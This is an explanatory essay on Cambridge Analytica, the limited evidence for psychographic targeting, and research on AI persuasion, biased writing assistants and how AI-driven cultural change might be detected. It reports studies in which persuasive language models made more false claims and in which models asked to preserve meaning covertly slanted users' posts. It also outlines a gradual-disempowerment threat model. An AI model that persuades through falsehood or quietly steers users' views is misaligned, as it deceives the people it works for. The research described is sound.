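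The 85% figure means that, given one Democrat and one Republican picked at random, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. That is easier than labelling 85% of individuals correctly. The model was weaker on personality than on party or race. The correlation between predicted and tested traits ranged from 0.29 for conscientiousness to 0.43 for openness to experience, so even for openness, likes accounted for less than a fifth of the variation between people. But personality tests are imprecise too, and for openness the model predicted people's scores nearly as well as an earlier sitting of the same test would.

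### How one app reached tens of millions of people

Cambridge Analytica was part of SCL, a British group of companies, and Alexander Nix ran both the firm and SCL's elections business. In early 2014 SCL approached researchers at the University of Cambridge about using this kind of prediction commercially. It reached an agreement with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer there who already had a Facebook app. Commissioner Noah Phillips described what followed in a 2019 ruling by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*). The firm was bankrupt by then and did not contest the facts, so there was no trial to test them, but British investigators reached similar conclusions.

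The scheme worked in four steps:

- Survey companies paid Americans a few dollars to answer questions and let Kogan's app collect their Facebook data, including their likes.
- Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect the names, birthdates, locations and likes of those people's friends, unless the friends had changed their privacy settings.
- Kogan trained an algorithm on the people who had both answered the survey and supplied their likes. He then used it to estimate the personalities of their friends, for whom he had only likes. He generally needed at least ten likes to be confident of a score.
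- Kogan and SCL matched the profiles to voter records by name, date of birth and location.

Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app, which collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, about 200 per user. At least 30 million of them were identifiable Americans. Facebook later put the worldwide total at up to 87 million people.

Kogan was a valuable partner because his app could still collect data on its users' friends. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end this access, immediately for new apps but after a year for existing ones like Kogan's.

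About half of the survey participants at first refused to share their data. The app then promised not to download "your name or any other identifiable information", but it collected each user's Facebook ID, which leads to their profile. This false promise was the main basis of the FTC's case against the firm.

### From the Cruz campaign to the scandal

The Guardian reported in December 2015 that Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using the firm's Facebook-based profiles. Facebook demanded that Kogan and SCL delete the data, and both certified that they had. But Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, told Parliament in a letter that SCL's staff were still deleting copies in April 2017 (ICO 2020).

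Cruz's staff were unimpressed by the profiles. The New York Times reported in 2017 that in one early test, more than half of the Oklahoma voters whom the firm had identified as Cruz supporters favoured someone else. After Cruz withdrew, a Cambridge Analytica team joined Trump's digital operation in San Antonio, alongside staff from the Republican National Committee. The firm's executives told the same newspaper that they had never used psychographics for Trump. This admission is more credible because they had a commercial interest in claiming the opposite.

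The affair became a worldwide scandal in March 2018, when the Observer and The New York Times published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former employee. That same week Channel 4 News, a British television programme, broadcast undercover footage of Nix boasting about bribes and entrapment. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May.

The legal consequences for Facebook have continued for eight years. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, found that the latest settlement with American states was part of a much larger one about harm to children.

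| Who took action | What Facebook or Meta paid |
|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | £500,000 |
| US Federal Trade Commission, 2019 | $5 billion |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2019 | $100 million |
| Facebook users, in a class action | $725 million |
| 46 states and two territories, August 2026 | $459 million |

Meta's directors settled separately with the company's shareholders for $190 million. In Britain, SCL Elections paid an £18,000 fine for ignoring the regulator's order, and Nix received a seven-year ban on running companies.

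New Mexico refused to settle. In October 2026 a judge there ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, and Meta said it would appeal (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026)). Canada's Supreme Court heard a related appeal in March 2026 and reserved its decision. Facebook wants the court to overturn a ruling that the company broke privacy law by sharing users' data with app developers (MLex's *Facebook appeal of Canadian privacy commissioner win draws comments from intervenors* (2026)).

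These cases concern privacy and honesty, so a $25 billion judgment is not evidence that anyone's advertising changed votes. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, on subjects including data privacy, hate speech and its investigation of other apps (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*).

### What the British regulator found

The ICO carried out the most thorough investigation of the firm, examining 42 computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents. Its letter casts doubt on much of what the firm had told clients. SCL's marketing material claimed "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO concluded "may have been an exaggeration".

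The letter's figures allow a rough check of the claim, which implies about 1.15 trillion data points. The ICO listed some of the firm's datasets as of September 2015, including 3,000 data points each on 100 million people, 500 each on 160 million and 570 Facebook likes each for 30 million. With the smaller sets, these total about 400 billion. The letter also gives an estimate of just over 130 billion for the commercial data the firm bought. The ICO did not have a complete list, but the shortfall is large. Only ten data points per person were psychographic, and those covered 30 million people.

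The methods were ordinary too. SCL's analysts mostly used free software libraries, trying several standard models on each dataset and keeping whichever predicted best. The ICO saw no sign of proprietary technology. It thought the models were probably much less accurate for new people than for the people in the training data. It also found that some SCL staff doubted the results and worried about what their leaders were claiming in public.

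The ICO found that the firm had not taken part in the Brexit referendum campaign, beyond early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP). The firm did a limited analysis of UKIP's membership list for Leave.EU, one of the campaign groups. Kogan's data could not have helped, because he supplied SCL with data on registered American voters.

Some of the confusion about Brexit arose because AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that built software for SCL, also placed Facebook advertisements for Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign. Some witnesses called the company SCL's Canadian branch, which it denied. The ICO found that AggregateIQ had used Vote Leave's own data with Facebook's standard tools, for instance to find users who resembled people already on the campaign's lists.

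The ICO was much harsher about how the firm looked after data. It found Facebook data in personal Gmail accounts and on various servers, "with little thought for effective security measures". As the investigation progressed, SCL planned to move its data offshore to avoid the regulator, but it ceased trading before it could.

### Does the letter clear the firm?

Clarke's New Statesman article, *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled* (2020), treated the letter as nearly settling the matter. She was right that it discredited the image of a firm with unique powers. But she also wrote that the ICO had found the firm unable to predict personalities accurately, which overstates what the ICO reported. It had found scepticism within the firm and good reasons for doubt.

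The ICO also suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data, or models built from it, in the 2016 presidential election. It found evidence that SCL had applied similar personality-based models to the Republican National Committee's data, but it could not determine whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. This may never be settled, because some of the seized devices were damaged or encrypted and several senior figures refused to be interviewed.

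Cambridge Analytica's methods were ordinary, but they could still have done harm. A campaign can do a lot with voter files and standard software, and Barack Obama's campaigns had pioneered the use of Facebook data for targeting. The regulator was enforcing data protection law and did not try to measure whether the advertising had persuaded anyone.

### The "Deterrence" list

Four days before the ICO's letter, Channel 4 News published the most serious challenge to the view that the affair was mostly hype. In *Revealed*, Rabkin, Basnett and colleagues reported on a leaked database from Trump's 2016 campaign that covered almost 200 million Americans. An algorithm had sorted millions of voters in 16 battleground states into eight groups. Trump's chief data scientist later described one group, called "Deterrence", as people the campaign hoped would not vote.

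The list contained 3.5 million Black Americans. In Georgia, Black people made up 32% of the population and 61% of the list. In Wisconsin the figures were 5.4% and 17%.

Party loyalty could account for much of this. Clinton won about 45% of the vote in Georgia. If Black people made up 32% of the state's voters and nine in ten of them chose her, they supplied about 64% of her votes (0.32 × 0.9 ÷ 0.45). So Georgia's list looks roughly like a random sample of Clinton's supporters. The same calculation for Wisconsin gives about 10%, well below 17%, so party alone doesn't explain the list there. Whatever the explanation, the campaign had labelled millions of citizens as people it hoped would not vote.

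Whether it acted on the label is less certain. Channel 4 saw a confidential document in which Cambridge Analytica reported spending $55,000 in Georgia to show African Americans a video of Clinton using the phrase "super predators". Before the election, Bloomberg Businessweek quoted a senior Trump official as saying, "We have three major voter suppression operations under way." But Trump's digital director said he was nearly certain the campaign had not targeted African Americans, and a data aide said the material went unused (The Washington Post, *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016*, 2020). Facebook had no public archive of political advertisements in 2016, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

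Channel 4 noted that Black turnout fell in 2016 for the first time in 20 years. According to US Census Bureau surveys, it dropped from about 67% to 60%, roughly its level in 2004, before Obama ran. His absence from the ballot is the simplest explanation for most of the fall. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon told Clarke that closed polling stations and restrictive voting laws had probably mattered far more than advertisements. Channel 4's own Krishnan Guru-Murthy called the effect "impossible to measure", CNN (2020) reported.

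The reporting therefore supports a charge of attempted voter suppression much better than a claim about psychographics. A campaign that wants to discourage Clinton's supporters from voting needs to know their party and how often they vote, but not whether they are introverts.

### Do people respond to advertisements that match their personality?

The strongest evidence for psychographic targeting comes from advertisements for cosmetics and games. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran three advertising campaigns on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers selected them by a single like, such as one for "Stargate", which was associated with introversion.

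In the largest test, introverted and extraverted women saw advertisements for a beauty retailer written in either an introverted or an extraverted style. Advertisements that matched the viewer's personality reached about 1.58 million people and led to 238 purchases, while mismatched ones reached 1.55 million and led to 152. People were 54% more likely to buy after a matching advertisement, with 15 purchases per 100,000 people rather than 10. The number of clicks did not differ.

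In the second test, for a crossword app, matching helped only with people low in openness. Of those who saw the advertisement written for them, 0.96% installed the app, compared with 0.41% of those who saw the other one. People high in openness responded about equally to both.

Kosinski told Stanford's business school that the results confirmed such targeting works as a tool of mass persuasion (Andrews 2018). Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in a letter to the journal that the study was not a true randomised experiment. An advertiser can choose an audience, but Facebook's software selects which members see each advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond.

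Suppose an audience contains retired people who love crosswords and teenagers who don't. If the software shows the traditional advertisement mostly to the retired people and the unconventional one mostly to the teenagers, the traditional one will produce more installs even if the wording makes no difference. The study's figures suggest that delivery was uneven. Among people low in openness, one advertisement reached 18,210 and the other 8,926, although differences in bidding might also explain the gap.

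Matz and her colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to account for their results. Their design rules out the explanation that one advertisement was simply better, because each ran with both audiences. But it cannot guarantee that the two advertisements reached similar people within each audience. Researchers have since demonstrated the same problem in a real test on an advertising platform (American Marketing Association, *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, 2025). So the 54% is best treated as suggestive evidence about cheap purchases rather than votes.

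### How persuadable are voters?

Voters in a general election are much harder to persuade than shoppers. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact had zero effect on people's choice of candidate. Contact early in a campaign sometimes changed minds, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day. Most of the experiments tested visits, phone calls and letters, and few tested online advertising.

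They did find that persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. It could also work in a general election when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and a campaign invested heavily in finding the voters who would mind. That is targeting based on people's views on an issue rather than their personality.

Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race on 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small across viewers and messages. This weakens the case for targeting, which helps only if some people respond to a message much more than others do.

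In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues found more potential in microtargeting, which means tailoring messages to individuals or narrow groups based on any characteristic. They tested policy advertisements on survey participants and trained a model to predict which would work best on whom. They then compared microtargeting with simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the single best advertisement. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, microtargeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the simpler strategies.

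Other results from the same study count against Cambridge Analytica's sales pitch, even though that finding seems to support it. Matching advertisements to more than one characteristic brought no further gain, so a campaign would not have needed thousands of data points per person. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues tested. Participants also gave their opinions soon after watching the advertisements in a survey, whereas voters scrolling through Facebook may barely notice them.

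The most relevant evidence on deterring voters is an experiment during the 2020 election, which Minali Aggarwal and colleagues reported in 2023. A campaign spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertisements against Trump, aimed at about two million people in battleground states. Turnout did not change on average. It rose by 0.4 percentage points among people leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump. Only the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, so the fall among Trump leaners could easily be due to chance.

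### What a small effect is worth in votes

Even a tiny effect can matter in a close election. Trump won Michigan in 2016 by 10,704 votes. Suppose his campaign showed online advertisements to a million people there who were going to vote, and one in 500 switched from Clinton to Trump as a result. Those 2,000 switches would change the margin by 4,000 votes, because each one takes a vote from Clinton and gives it to Trump.

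If tailoring made the advertisements 70% more effective, as in the better of Tappin's results, the number of people who switched would rise to 3,400 and the change in the margin to 6,800. Tailoring would account for 2,800 of that change, about a quarter of Trump's lead. For the advertisements to account for the whole lead, they would have had to switch about 5,350 people, or one in 187.

Keeping opposing voters at home is less efficient, because each person who stays home changes the margin by only one vote. If deterrence advertisements reached 200,000 of Clinton's supporters and lowered their turnout by 0.3 percentage points, she would lose 600 votes.

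These assumptions are generous, because one switch in 500 is more than Kalla and Broockman's best estimate and Clinton's advertising pushed voters the other way. To win the election, she would also have needed Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, which she lost by about 23,000 and 44,000 votes. Still, most experiments cannot detect an effect this small, so no study can prove that targeting did not tip Michigan. Studies also cannot rule out that the weather, the candidates' travel schedules or anything else that might have moved one voter in 200 did so.

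### Does personalisation help a chatbot persuade?

Trump's 2016 campaign posted almost six million versions of its Facebook advertisements, according to Rabkin and colleagues. A language model can write a separate message for each voter. Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether this makes personalisation more effective.

Some studies found that targeted messages had an advantage. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT wrote to suit people's psychological profiles had more influence than unpersonalised ones, across studies with 1,788 participants in total. Simchon and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reported the same for political advertisements matched to personality, and showed that a model could produce and check such advertisements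 automatically. But their participants rated how persuasive the advertisements were, and people may prefer a message in their own style without changing their minds. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), telling people about the targeting did not remove the effect.

Studies that measured changes in political opinion have mostly found little or no benefit from tailoring messages. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts gave GPT-4 demographic and political details about each of several thousand participants. The tailored messages shifted opinion by 4.8 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) likewise reports that messages written by a language model changed people's attitudes, but that customising them added little.

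The main exception is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than a human when it had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and party, but it had no significant advantage without them. This suggests that personalisation helps, though each version of the debate had few participants.

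The best guide is therefore a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the models' persuasive effect on average. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and instructing it to use a better strategy raised it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models gave the most information and also made more false claims.

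Chatbots can change opinions, at least among people who agree to talk to one, but they seem to do it mainly by supplying arguments that work on nearly everyone. Cambridge Analytica's theory was almost the opposite, that persuasive power came from knowing each voter's psychology. The models in these studies are much less capable than those available at the end of 2026, and a newer model might make better use of personal details.

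### Why people confuse targeting with ranking

A campaign that uses deliberate targeting decides what it wants people to think or do, then picks an audience and a message. Engagement-based ranking has no such aim, so any political effect it has is, in Shah's terms, a side effect. A company can stop a targeted campaign by refusing the advertiser's business or cutting off its access to data, but to remove a side effect it has to change the ranking formula for all its users.

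Ad targeting and algorithmic ranking overlap in practice. Facebook's software helps decide who sees an advertisement, so a campaign may reach a skewed audience it did not choose. Campaigns can also exploit ranking without buying ads. Some European parties told Facebook they had done this by attacking their opponents.

The scandal made it easier to confuse ad targeting with recommendation algorithms. Both involve Facebook, use the same personal data and choose content in ways that users cannot see. Former Cambridge Analytica staff also repeated the firm's sales claims as confessions. In the documentary *The Great Hack* (2019), Brittany Kaiser, once its head of business development, said the firm had bombarded persuadable people "until they voted for our candidate". This sounded like proof to viewers who already suspected that Facebook's algorithms were manipulating them. Simon argues that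 Trump's victory and Brexit shocked people, who found it simpler to blame a new technology than to weigh several long-term causes.

The errors about Cambridge Analytica have persisted. Simchon and colleagues' 2024 article opens by stating that the firm took part in the Vote Leave campaign, four years after the ICO reported that it had not. The weakness of one company's personality profiles has no bearing on whether ranking rewards angry posts, so it would also be a mistake to conclude that worries about ranking are exaggerated because the firm oversold itself.

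In 2020 a Facebook spokesperson told Channel 4 that "what happened with Cambridge Analytica couldn't happen today". That is plausible for Kogan's method, since apps lost access to friends' data in 2015. But that change did not affect how the News Feed ranked posts. Facebook began giving more weight to comments in January 2018, two months before the scandal broke, and continued to do so during the public debate about personality quizzes.

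## Would further change driven by AI be noticed?

Some writers on AI fear that people will find further changes hard to notice, because recommendation systems have already altered the society that would have to notice them. The argument runs together four ideas:

- A society that reasons worse notices less. If feeds have damaged public debate, people will be slower to spot any new problem, including one that AI causes.
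- People judge change against what they are used to. Someone who has only known an angry feed may take it as normal.
- No unexposed group remains. When nearly everyone uses a technology, researchers have nobody to compare the users with.
- People often don't feel influence while it is happening, so they can't report it.

The ideas about reasoning and habit are much weaker if the earlier distortion was small. But even if feeds had never changed anyone's mind, change driven by AI would be hard to notice, because there is no comparison group and people have difficulty sensing when they are being influenced.

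### From persuasion tools to "memetic capture"

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, an essay from when GPT-3 was new, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined campaigns getting better at testing messages, companies retraining popular chatbots to promote an ideology, and software coaching people on how to win over a particular target. If such tools improved faster than people's defences, he expected fewer and more powerful ideologies, and a society "worse at noticing and solving problems in general", which would include problems with AI.

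Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation. He expected defences to improve too, leaving only a modest deterioration, and gave a 5% chance that the issue matters more than AI alignment. His evidence that the decline had already begun was his impression that collective reasoning had got worse over the previous decade, despite Google and Wikipedia.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could slowly deprive people of influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover. It draws on evolution to describe culture as ideas and practices that compete to spread and, until now, have needed people to carry them. Beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear as those communities lost out to others, which roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems write, select and pass on much of what people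 read, harmful ideas could spread without depending on people to carry them, and faster than societies learn to resist them.

Kulveit and colleagues think people may not appreciate this protection, since nobody has lived without it. But they also write that society has "slowly and painfully grown more aware" of spam, online radicalization and the dangers of social media algorithms, and they worry that AI will outpace this learning.

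Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, calls the loss of cultural power "self-concealing". People notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting, but because culture shapes what they want, they may experience an altered culture as a change of taste rather than a loss. Sahoo adds that this is no longer speculative, because recommendation algorithms have already proved capable of radicalising political discourse, shifting elections and eroding trust in institutions.

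### Does the precedent hold up?

Sahoo cites two works for that claim, and neither supports it well. One is *The Relevance of Algorithms*, a 2014 book chapter by the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie. He offers "a conceptual map" of questions to ask, such as what algorithms leave out and how users adapt to them. He warns against putting technology "in the explanatory driver's seat", and writes that how algorithms change people's worldviews is "easy to theorize, but substantially more difficult to document".

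The other work, James Webster's book *The Marketplace of Attention* (2014), leans the opposite way. According to a Social Science Research Council summary, Webster argues that audiences overlap heavily and that their fragmentation does not signal polarization. Helles, in *Book Review*, likewise reports Webster's view that almost everyone makes substantial use of mainstream outlets. Both works appeared two years before the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's first victory, so they can't show that algorithms shifted those votes. Kulveit and colleagues cite them for a much smaller claim, that technology has changed how people track culture.

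There is better evidence for some of Sahoo's claims, including those about the shift in some users' opinions on X and the effect of mobile internet on trust in governments. But mobile internet is not a ranking system, and none of the ranking experiments has shown an effect on an election result.

People also noticed the possible harm from recommendation systems early, and may well have exaggerated it. Eli Pariser was warning about filter bubbles in 2011, and Senate hearings, a Netflix documentary and hundreds of studies followed. People still disagree about the size of the harm and its cause. Further change driven by AI therefore seems more likely to start a long argument, still unsettled when the technology changes again, than to go unnoticed.

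### Reasoning and memory

There is little evidence that feeds have made people worse at noticing things. If Facebook had badly damaged its users' understanding of public affairs, one might expect a break from it to help, but the 2020 deactivation study did not find that people who left became clearly better informed.

However, that study did not measure how well people reason, and societies rely on journalists, officials and researchers to notice much of what changes. A newsroom that chases engagement could neglect a slow-moving story even if its readers reasoned as well as ever. Kokotajlo could therefore be right because of supply effects.

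The problem of shifting baselines is better known from fishing. In 1995 the biologist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of fisheries scientists treated fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so underestimated the long decline. Old catch records can correct this, and old surveys can do the same for political attitudes. Few Americans remember exactly how they felt about the other party in 1978, but surveys show that affective polarization has roughly doubled since then.

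Records only help if the standard of comparison stays fixed, and in an index that Sahoo proposes, it can change. To monitor diversity, a regulator would divide the variety of AI-generated culture by the variety of human culture in the same country, with a maximum of 1. Suppose human culture scores 4 and AI culture scores 3, which gives 0.75. If AI then makes human culture more uniform, so that it also scores 3, the index rises to 1 although variety has fallen. Sahoo acknowledges the problem and would have citizens' assemblies recalibrate the minimum. Comparing both scores with human culture in a fixed year would be simpler.

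Changed preferences are a harder problem because objections to AI's influence on culture look like evidence of harm, while Sahoo can take a lack of objections as evidence of capture. A claim that fits both outcomes needs an independent check, such as a comparison with what people wanted before the change. Carroll's team made this kind of comparison in their simulation by scoring recommendations against users' original tastes.

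### Influence that people don't feel

Experiments with writing assistants provide the clearest evidence that people can be influenced without noticing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for one of the assisted groups and criticise it for the other.

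People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the effect was smaller but still clear among those who took four to six minutes. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided.

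Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Among those who already agreed with it, 10% called its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. About 34% of those who agreed and 20% of those who disagreed thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

The low figures for reported influence are less alarming than they look, because many of those who denied that the assistant had changed their thinking could have been right. The share of people who approved of social media rose by ten percentage points, so the assistant may have changed the answers of as few as one person in ten. But Jakesch and colleagues could detect the shift only because they had an unaided group for comparison, and asking people whether the assistant had swayed them would not have revealed it.

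A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, repeated the finding with 2,582 people and more contentious subjects. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that in one of its two experiments, a biased assistant moved the attitudes of people writing about standardised testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

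In the other experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty. They warned some participants in advance that the assistant was biased, but the warning made no difference. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings did reduce how much of an AI system's bias people picked up while classifying tissue samples. That task has right answers, which may make it easier to act on a warning.

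The researchers built these assistants to be slanted, and they measured opinions only over the short term. Nobody knows whether the shifts last or whether repeated use adds to them. Still, ordinary tools could plausibly shift opinions in the same way. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw.

### Assistants between people and what they read

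A feed selects from posts that other people wrote. An assistant can also summarise those posts, rewrite them or answer a question without showing any of them. An agent can decide what to look up and act on what it finds. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land.

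Personal agents have far fewer users so far. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's agent within a month and a half. Fortune reported that on 2 December OpenAI opened its own agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. These agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases for users.

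An AI assistant can have a slant even when its makers did not ask for one. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still tended to push the posts in a consistent direction, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, perhaps because they were trained on much the same text. Comparing users of different assistants could therefore miss a bias the assistants share.

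Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when an assistant edits everything people tell one another. Each person's opinion, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), is a mixture of the view they started with and the edited views they hear. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 and gives that starting view 20% of the weight. The assistant moves every message a tenth of the way towards 0.8, so a post at 0.5 reads as 0.53. Opinion *x* settles where

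*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1 × 0.8)

which gives 0.586. The shift of 0.086 is almost three times as large as the first edit, because people repeat one another's altered views and the assistant alters them again. But if people gave their starting views half the weight, the shift would be only 0.027, slightly less than the edit. A slant too small to notice in one post can add up, provided that people are easily swayed by one another.

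Some changes would not favour either side. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a language model to write about whether money buys happiness were 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position than people without one. People might be less likely to notice a drift towards blandness than one towards anger, because blandness gives nobody an obvious grievance.

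Assistants are easier to audit than feeds in one respect, because outsiders can give a model the same text a thousand times and compare the responses. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with X's "Explain this post" feature, using the instructions X had published for its Grok model. The context Grok supplied agreed with anti-abortion posts more often than with pro-choice ones, and the team traced the difference to a single guideline. Tests like this are less informative about what an assistant tells someone after months of private conversation.

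### A change that researchers caught quickly

The spread of words that chatbots use unusually often is a good test of whether researchers can detect a change after almost everyone has been exposed to its cause. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and "delve", one of these words, soon became more common in scientific abstracts. Scientists may simply have been pasting in ChatGPT's text. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at speech, using 824,634 podcast episodes that they had screened for unscripted conversation.

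ChatGPT could have influenced any English speaker, directly or through other people, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They compared "delve" with a weighted mixture of other words whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than this comparison predicted 13 to 18 months after the release (uncertainty range 22% to 63%).

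The use of "delve" then fell, to 15% below the predicted level by the end of the data. The fall began as a new free model arrived and people learned to recognise the word as a sign of chatbot text. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, stayed more common than predicted. Public awareness may have reduced the use of "delve" without affecting less famous examples.

Yakura and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time.

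This is encouraging because the researchers found the change within two years and without any company's help. They could do this because publishers and podcasters had kept their old material. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also drew on podcasts, and *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a computing conference.

But conditions for detecting this change were unusually favourable. Yakura and colleagues call it a "rare window of measurement" because for about 18 months millions of people used one dominant model with a very distinctive vocabulary. GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve", and researchers would find it harder to trace the influence of several models with subtler habits. Changes in word use are also easier to measure than gradual changes in what people consider fair or worth reading about.

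Researchers can also now run experiments that re-rank feeds without a platform's cooperation. But on the largest platforms they rely on browser extensions, which don't reach the feeds on people's phones.

### Which records would make change visible?

Archived feeds would show what people saw at the time. The gaps in the evidence on Myanmar show how much researchers lose without them. For AI assistants, the nearest equivalent would be to ask every new model the same questions and keep the answers. Researchers would need to do this as models come out, because companies retire old versions.

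A long-term holdout group would help to establish whether a new algorithm caused a change. The company chooses some users at random and leaves them on the old system for years, as Twitter did when it introduced its ranked timeline. Suppose a new system shifts some attitude by 0.02 standard deviations a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that after one year, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group. After five years the difference would have grown to 0.1 standard deviations, and about 1,600 people in each group would be enough.

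This assumes that the effect keeps accumulating and that people stay in their groups. The holdout should also begin before most people have tried the new system, because the experiment on X suggests that first exposure may have lasting effects. Like other experiments on individuals, a holdout misses effects that reach everyone. Releasing a product in some regions before others would capture more of those effects, as the uneven spread of 3G did by accident.

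Repeated surveys are the cheapest of these records, and researchers can run them without any company's permission. They have to start early and use the same wording each time. A survey that began asking in 2026 how people form their opinions, and how often they consult an AI assistant, would give researchers in 2036 a baseline. It would show whether the answers had changed, but it could not separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that happened in those ten years.

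### Who can get the data?

Companies hold the most useful records, and some have made them harder to obtain. Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and academics used to follow public posts. Meta now directs approved researchers to a replacement, the Content Library.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to request data from platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Article 40 requires these companies to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data to study "systemic risks", which include harm to elections and public debate. The detailed rules for internal data took effect in October 2025.

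The Commission has begun to enforce the law. In October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard for researchers to obtain, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for the same kind of failure. But companies that must share data on request don't have to run holdout experiments or archive every feed, so some of the records researchers most need may never exist.

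The law also covers assistants less well than feeds. These duties apply to an assistant only if the Commission designates it, or the service it belongs to, as a very large platform or search engine. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that existing EU legislation may not be enough to address the risks of AI that mediates people's opinions. Privacy is another obstacle, because conversations with an assistant can be far more personal than public posts. Users can download their chat histories and donate them to researchers, but those willing to do so are unlikely to be typical.
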